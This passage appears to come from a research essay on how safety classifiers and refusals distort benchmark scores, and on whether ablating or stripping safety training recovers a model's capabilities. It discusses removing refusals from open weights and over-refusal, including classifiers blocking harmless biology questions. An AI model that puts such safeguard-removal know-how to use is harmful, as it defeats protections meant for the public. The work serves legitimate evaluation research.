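### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

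Most of Fable 5's refusals probably came from Anthropic's classifiers rather than from the model itself. These are separate, smaller AI models that screen for dangerous requests and outputs, and they can block a question before it reaches Fable 5.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine from outside the system what caused the refusals, but classifiers were probably the cause, based on their records. On the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text, only a signal that the system had stopped. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked.

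Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that another model hadn't stepped in. Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer blocked questions, yet the records named Fable 5 in all 1,945 refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, attributes this to the programming interface that most evaluators use, which returns a plain refusal unless the tester has turned the fallback on. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically. Anthropic then confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In most of these cases the model probably never received the question, although Okonkwo and colleagues describe its main limitation as its willingness to engage.

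The distinction matters a great deal for stripping. Editing a model's weights does nothing about a classifier that runs outside them. Switching the classifier off, on the other hand, gives back exactly the same model. With M₁ as the released model, the cost of the classifier is

Φ(M₁, classifier off) − Φ(M₁, classifier on)

and both terms contain identical weights. There is no residue and no damage, so removing the safeguard after the fact really does recover the model as it was without it, unlike ablation.

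Usually only the developer can run a model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic has published one approximate comparison, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1, the configuration with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9. The 5.1-point gap probably understates how much the safeguards lower the score, because Mythos has some safeguards too and because Claude Opus models completed the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

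Points lost to classifier blocks are not part of the alignment tax, if the tax means the loss from safety training. A tester measuring the tax therefore has to count blocks and refusals separately. The institute's software makes this possible because a classifier block comes with its own stop signal, and often a category such as "cyber" or "bio", while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Okonkwo and colleagues instead combine the two, counting a response as refused if it has the stop signal or contains a stock refusal phrase.

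Scoring refusals as wrong answers is especially risky when the released model runs on a company's servers and the stripped copy runs on the tester's own machine. The company may filter requests before they reach the model, and the tester's copy has no such filter. The stripped copy could then answer more questions even if the edit had removed none of the safety training.

### How evaluators scored Fable 5

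Professional evaluators had to decide what to do about the blocked questions, and their choices produced very different scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, let Opus 4.8 answer them and published a blended score. Opus stepped in on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the company's main index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it stepped in on 9 per cent, and the combination scored 53 per cent, a record at the time. A blended score is

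(1 − r)a + rf

where f is the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked questions. It tells a customer who uses the fallback what to expect. As a measure of Fable 5 it has an obvious flaw, since the term rf comes from another model.

Vals AI, another evaluation company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that refusals were frequent, especially on questions about biology and computer security. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, and from second place to 94th. Opus had correctly answered the questions that account for this 37.6-point drop, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the test.

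Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of these, against 23.8 for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 for Opus 4.8. This is fairer than comparing one model's score on only the tasks it answered with another's score on all of them, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the rest.

In September, Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with two Opus models as fallbacks. Blocks affected 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, one of the tests in its suite. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for it, and a third follows from the same counts:

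| Treatment of the 195 affected tasks | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Completed with an Opus model | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Left out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

If Fable 5.1 had done every task alone, it could have scored anywhere from 10.7 to 85.1 per cent. The pass rate was 16 per cent on the affected tasks and 42 per cent on the others. The scores can't show whether this is because the affected tasks were harder or because the Opus models are weaker at them.

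### Scores that change while the model stays the same

A developer can also retune a classifier without changing the model, and Anthropic did so more than once. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that after Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity classifier, the model scored 54.8 per cent on a software-engineering test that Mercor runs, about 10 points below its June result. Mercor attributes the drop to harmless coding requests that the new classifier sent to Opus 4.8.

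Scores should have risen in August, when Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, reducing biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. If Fable 5's refusals on MedQA fell by the same proportion and its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 96.6 per cent, its raw score would rise from 79.7 to about 94 per cent. A 14-point gain would normally suggest a much better model, but the weights would be the same.

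Research biology was still off limits, which is why LatchBio still got so many refusals in September. Across 10,552 runs, Fable 5.1 refused every long task and nearly all tasks on biosecurity and drug development, but it never refused a question about animals such as zebrafish or mice. Its refusal rate also depended on the software it ran in. On one benchmark, it refused 16.8 per cent of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3 per cent in another program called Pi.

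For computer security, Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, but it reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current version, which keeps the two levels of safeguards. Because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, a refusal rate should be reported with the date, the testing software and the model.

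### Tests that never register a refusal

Some tests take the most probable of the listed options as the model's answer, as Abliterlitics did for MMLU-Pro. This causes the opposite error, because a model can get credit for a question it would refuse to answer. Suppose a released model gives a probability of 0.96 to the first word of a refusal, 0.03 to option B, and 0.01 to the other options together. A user would almost always see a refusal, but the test records B and gives the model the point if B is correct.

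If stripping raised the probability of B to 0.9, the score would not change, so such a test can't detect that the model has become more useful.

Ignoring refusals in this way is an advantage when measuring knowledge. Every question counts, so a model can't improve its score by refusing the hard ones, and the tester doesn't have to guess how hard the refused questions were. But the software compares very small probabilities, which may be a less reliable guide to what the model knows than an answer it would give.

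### Loss to the user and loss of competence

There is a good case for counting a refused harmless question as a failure. In June, an anonymous tester sent 120 ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5 and described the results in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 from high-school biology, one of which concerned natural selection among giraffes. They blocked fewer of the virology questions, 11 of 15, and none on mathematics or philosophy. A student who asks about the giraffes and gets an error message gains nothing from the model's knowledge of evolution, so the raw score, which counts the refusal as a wrong answer, is accurate for that student.

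The model still understands evolution just as well, and the developer can make that knowledge available again by adjusting a filter. Anyone who uses a raw score full of refusals to judge how dangerous leaked weights would be will underestimate what the model can do.

Which view is right depends on what the benchmark is used to measure. On over-refusal tests like those that Yoon and colleagues used, every request is harmless, so each refusal makes the model less useful. On a test of writing computer exploits, the developer intended many of the refusals, and counting them as lost usefulness treats a working safeguard as a defect.

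A tester can accommodate both views by reporting the refusal rate, raw accuracy and answered-only accuracy together. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, does part of this. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, it counts refused attempts as failures and reports the refusal rate beside the score. On another benchmark, it records any refusal during an attempt. An agent there can refuse at one point and still earn points later, so a tester can't assume that every refusal on long tasks like these is a failure.

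Comparing a released model with a stripped one calls for one more number, the accuracy of both on the questions that the released model answered. Suppose a released model refuses 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 of the other 900 right. A stripped version answers everything, getting 75 of the 100 and 711 of the 900:

| Measure | Released | Stripped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 10.0% | 0.0% | −10.0 |
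| Raw accuracy | 72.0% | 78.6% | +6.6 |
| Answered-only accuracy | 80.0% | 78.6% | −1.4 |
| Accuracy on the 900 questions both answered | 80.0% | 79.0% | −1.0 |

Raw accuracy rose 6.6 points, with 7.5 points gained from newly answered questions and 0.9 lost on the others. Answered-only accuracy exaggerates that loss because the newly answered questions were slightly harder. The last row compares the models on identical questions, so refusals can't affect it. As with TruthfulQA, the one-point drop there does not necessarily mean the model was damaged.

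## Checks against a model trained without safety data

A lower score after stripping is damage only if the model would have scored higher had it never received safety training. Outsiders can't retrain a large released model without safety data, but they can train two small models, one with safety data and one without. Yoon and colleagues did this to check their main study, which used stripped models to compare how much safety training degrades a model for users of different languages.

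### Two models that differ in a quarter of their data

Both models started as Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion parameters, and neither was ablated. They were trained on the same 60,000 instructions, balanced across six languages. One was also trained on 20,000 more ordinary instructions from the same multilingual source, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples chosen to follow the recipe of OLMo 3, an open model. The safety data contained harmful requests to refuse, along with examples of when declining is appropriate and when it is excessive.

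The judge from the main study then compared the two models' answers to harmless requests that look harmful. Safety Cost is again the win rate of the model without safety training, so 50 per cent is a draw. The table gives the results, in per cent, above those for the released Qwen3-32B and its stripped version:

| Model pair | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Thai | Non-English mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
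| Trained pair, 8B | 57.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 41.6 |
| Released and stripped, 32B | 57.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

Korean is missing because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

Yoon and colleagues claim only that a Safety Cost also appears without ablation and that its direction agrees with the earlier estimate. They had the resources to train only one model family, Qwen3, the one in which English users have the highest Safety Cost. The Qwen3 pair therefore can't confirm their main finding, from Gemma and Qwen2.5, that the Safety Cost is higher for other users. But they also argue that if ablation introduced artifacts of its own, "there would be no reason for the two to agree".

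### What the agreement is worth

The difference between the two English figures is too small for the experiment to detect. Each figure is based on 300 prompts, so even a simple count of wins and losses would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such counts would have a standard error of about 4. Some of the prompts also differed, because Yoon and colleagues replaced OR-Bench with another collection, FalseReject, for the trained pair. The choice of collection matters. In the main study, Gemma's English Safety Cost was 7.5 per cent on OR-Bench but 21.0 per cent on XSTest.

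Even exact agreement would not show that stripping is accurate, because the two pairs differ in size and recipe. Let t₈ and t₃₂ be what safety training really costs the small and the large model, in points of win rate. Let e be the error from stripping, with residue and damage combined. Then

Cost from the trained pair = 50 + t₈

Cost from the stripped model = 50 + t₃₂ − e

In English, t₈ is 7.9 and t₃₂ − e is 7.4. If safety training lowers both models' scores by the same amount, e is only 0.5. But if it lowers the released model's score by 15 points, e is 7.6. The experiment doesn't measure t₃₂, so it can't distinguish these cases.

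The pattern across languages is also weak evidence. English ranks first in both rows, which would happen one time in five if the order in one row were random. In the trained pair, the other four languages are within 4.3 points of one another, too close to rank with confidence.

English could also be expected to come first in the trained pair because all its safety data was in English. A model that learns to refuse in English may refuse less readily in Thai, and so lose fewer comparisons there. The released Qwen3 could show the same pattern for a different reason. Its stripped version wrote answers that were 26 per cent longer than the original's in English but only 12 per cent longer in Thai, and a judge may reward length. When Yoon and colleagues kept only answers of similar length, the average gap between English and these four languages shrank from 9.5 to 6.0 points. The extra length,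 an artifact of the edit, could therefore have contributed to the agreement.

The trained models also differ in their ordinary training data. The model without safety data was trained on about 13,300 ordinary examples in each language, while the safety-trained model was trained on 10,000 in each, plus 20,000 in English from different sources. The extra examples should have given the model without safety data an advantage outside English, yet the judge preferred the safety-trained model there. Perhaps the safety data taught a style of answer that the judge liked.

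That preference shows that a Safety Cost below 50 per cent can arise without any edit. The low figures for Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the main study might therefore partly reflect better answers from safety training, although 41.6 is far above Gemma's 17.5.

The two estimates differ most for Chinese, which is 16.4 points below English in the trained pair and 1.8 below in the stripped one. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training in Chinese by Qwen's developer, whereas their own recipe included no safety data in any language but English. The explanation is plausible, since the released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to fewer harmful requests in Chinese than in any other language tested. But if a difference in recipe can explain the 14.6-point gap between the estimates for Chinese, it could also have produced their agreement for English.

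### Stripping the safety-trained model

A better test is to train a matched pair of models, one with safety data and one without, then strip the safety training from the first and compare the result with the second. Yoon and colleagues already had both models, so this would have taken them little extra work.

As before, M₀ is the model without safety data, M₁ the safety-trained one and M_S its stripped version. Because the test measures all three scores, it gives the true tax as well as the estimate. Total scores aren't enough, though, because errors on different questions can cancel. Suppose the three models answer 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

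| M₀ | M₁ | M_S | Questions | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Stripping restored a loss |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Residue: the loss remains |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 10 | Damage |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Residue: a gain from safety training remains |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Stripping undid a gain |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 23 | A side effect of the edit, or luck |
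| Right | Right | Right | 670 | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 237 | None |

M₀ gets 720 right, M₁ 700 and M_S 720, so the estimated tax equals the true tax of 2 points. But stripping restored only 15 of the 40 correct answers that safety training had lost. M_S matches M₀'s total mainly because it also correctly answered 23 questions that both other models got wrong.

M₀ and M_S disagree on 70 questions here, but some of that disagreement could be due to chance, because two models trained on identical data with different random seeds also disagree on some questions. A tester should therefore train M₀ at least twice, with different seeds. If the two copies also disagree on about 70 questions, M_S matches M₀ as well as a second training run does. If they disagree on only 20, M_S differs systematically from both.

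If the stripped model mostly agrees with M₁ where M₁ and M₀ differ, some effects of safety training remain. Stripping has also damaged the model if it fails on questions that both M₀ and M₁ answer. Applying the same edit to M₀ would give a second measure of damage, because M₀ has no safety training to remove.

Erasing a random direction from M₁ is another control. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes this comparison on 1,000 MMLU questions for six models. Qwen3-32B fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent when the researchers erased its refusal direction, but scored 74.8 after a random edit. In the other five models, neither edit changed the score by more than 0.7 points. Qwen3-32B's drop therefore seems specific to the refusal direction, but without an M₀ no one can tell whether the model had those 2.1 points before safety training.

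Training M₀ and M_S on the same 10 safety examples could also show whether a stripped model relearns refusal faster than one that never learned it. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000, but they had no model like M₀ for comparison.

The test works only if safety training changed the scores. If M₀ and M₁ score equally well, a stripped model can match M₀ even if stripping restored nothing. The *Tulu 3* experiment suggests this could easily happen, since removing the safety data left most skills roughly the same. A tester can avoid the problem by training the model to refuse questions about a harmless subject it knows well, which creates a large drop in scores.

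### The nearest existing experiments

No published study seems to include the whole test, but several include parts of it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained models to refuse questions about who directed particular films, and added a defence meant to make the refusals harder to remove. They then removed the refusals from five models, which had refused nearly every question before and refused at most 3.1 per cent afterwards.

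The five models only partly recovered the ability to answer. They named the right director for between 0 and 46.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 56.5 to 61.1 per cent for refusal-trained models without the defence. But when choosing among four names, they ranked the right one first 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore suggest a nearly full recovery and miss the large loss seen in written answers.

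The gap is hard to interpret because the two measurements used different questions, and because Proud and Fram considered only removals that kept recognition high, which favours the recognition score. They say they can't separate surviving effects of the defence from disruption caused by the removal. They also don't report how well the models answered the film questions before learning to refuse them, which is the score M₀ would supply.

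*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) shows a similar gap between the information a model contains and the answers it gives. Models instructed to withhold an answer never gave it, but a simple classifier could recover it from their internal state every time. However, safety training can erase information from a model, while an instruction in a prompt can't because it leaves the weights unchanged.

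Agnihotri and colleagues come closest in design, since they stripped small models with and without safety work in pretraining. Their models allow a comparison between a stripped safety-pretrained model and an unstripped model trained on raw data. But they counted only refusals, on 100 prompts, and ran no ability tests. Even the raw-data model refused some harmful prompts, and it refused fewer after the edit, so matching M₀ doesn't mean reaching zero refusals.

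*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies the reverse process and includes the item-by-item comparison that the other studies lack. It restores the safety of a Qwen model that further training had made unsafe, then compares the restored model with the original by measuring the improbability each assigned to the text of each example. On harmful examples, the restored model's values correlated almost perfectly with the original's (0.996). On ordinary examples, the correlation rose from 0.014 to only 0.460. Restoring a model's behaviour on harmful requests evidently does not necessarily restore it elsewhere. Stripping might do better or worse, but this result is a good reason to test ordinary questions separately.

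### What access to helpful-only models would add

A developer's helpful-only model could provide the comparison at full scale, with the private data and later training stages that a small pair of models lacks. A developer that publishes weights could strip the safety training from its own released model and see how closely the result matches its helpful-only version.

What this would show depends on how the developer made that version. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. A developer that does so has no earlier model without safety training to retrieve, and has to build a helpful-only one. Anthropic describes its helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". This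 could mean that Anthropic left the training out, or that it trained the refusals away afterwards.

A helpful-only model made by training refusals away is itself a stripped model. It might agree closely with an ablated version because both contain the same residue of safety training. It may also have learned a general eagerness to comply, which the counterfactual model would lack. A model labeled helpful-only may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues note that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and that Anthropic never defined how often its earlier "low-refusal" models refused.

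Access to the weights would therefore be much more useful with a record of where the helpful-only model's training diverged from the release and what data replaced the safety data. Developers can produce a matched pair. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that OpenAI trained with a setup similar to that of its o4-mini reasoning model. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give the most helpful safe answer. Neither can serve as M₀ because both had safety training, but a third run without it would have provided M₀.

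### Why a small pair may not speak for a frontier model

An 8-billion-parameter model differs from a leading one in both size and training recipe, and the recipe may matter more. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models, this gap correlated only weakly with size (0.17), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Within the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families, the gap was larger after preference training than after supervised training, and larger still after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues' two models had only supervised training, so comparing them may understate the effects of a full recipe.

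The result also depends on the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly, then gave them all the same post-training. After post-training, a model pretrained with many extra examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for one pretrained on ordinary text. The extra text lowered average scores on capability tests by at most 4 points. A matched pair built on either base would hold these effects constant, but the starting point for its safety data would depend on which base was used.

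Such differences can stay hidden until late in training, so comparing a pair of models only after supervised training can miss them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model finished pretraining on different text, one on web pages and the other on safety material. They looked similar after supervised training, but identical preference training then weakened refusals much less in the version that had seen safety material.

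Some developers may also add safety data between pretraining and post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that doing so with Qwen3-4B cut the success rate of attacks from 11.4 to 5.9 per cent and raised a usefulness score from 63.7 to 75.0. Comparing two models that differ only in their post-training data can't measure this rise in usefulness, which may come partly from the additional training itself.

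Stripping doesn't work equally well on every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) applied the same kind of edit to OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The edit removed refusals cleanly in two families but only halved them in the third. The trained pair also answered without written-out reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found some of the largest losses from ablation in reasoning models. Even if a stripped 8-billion-parameter model matched its M₀ on every question, a tester would still have to repeat the test on a reasoning model before relying on the result for reasoning models.
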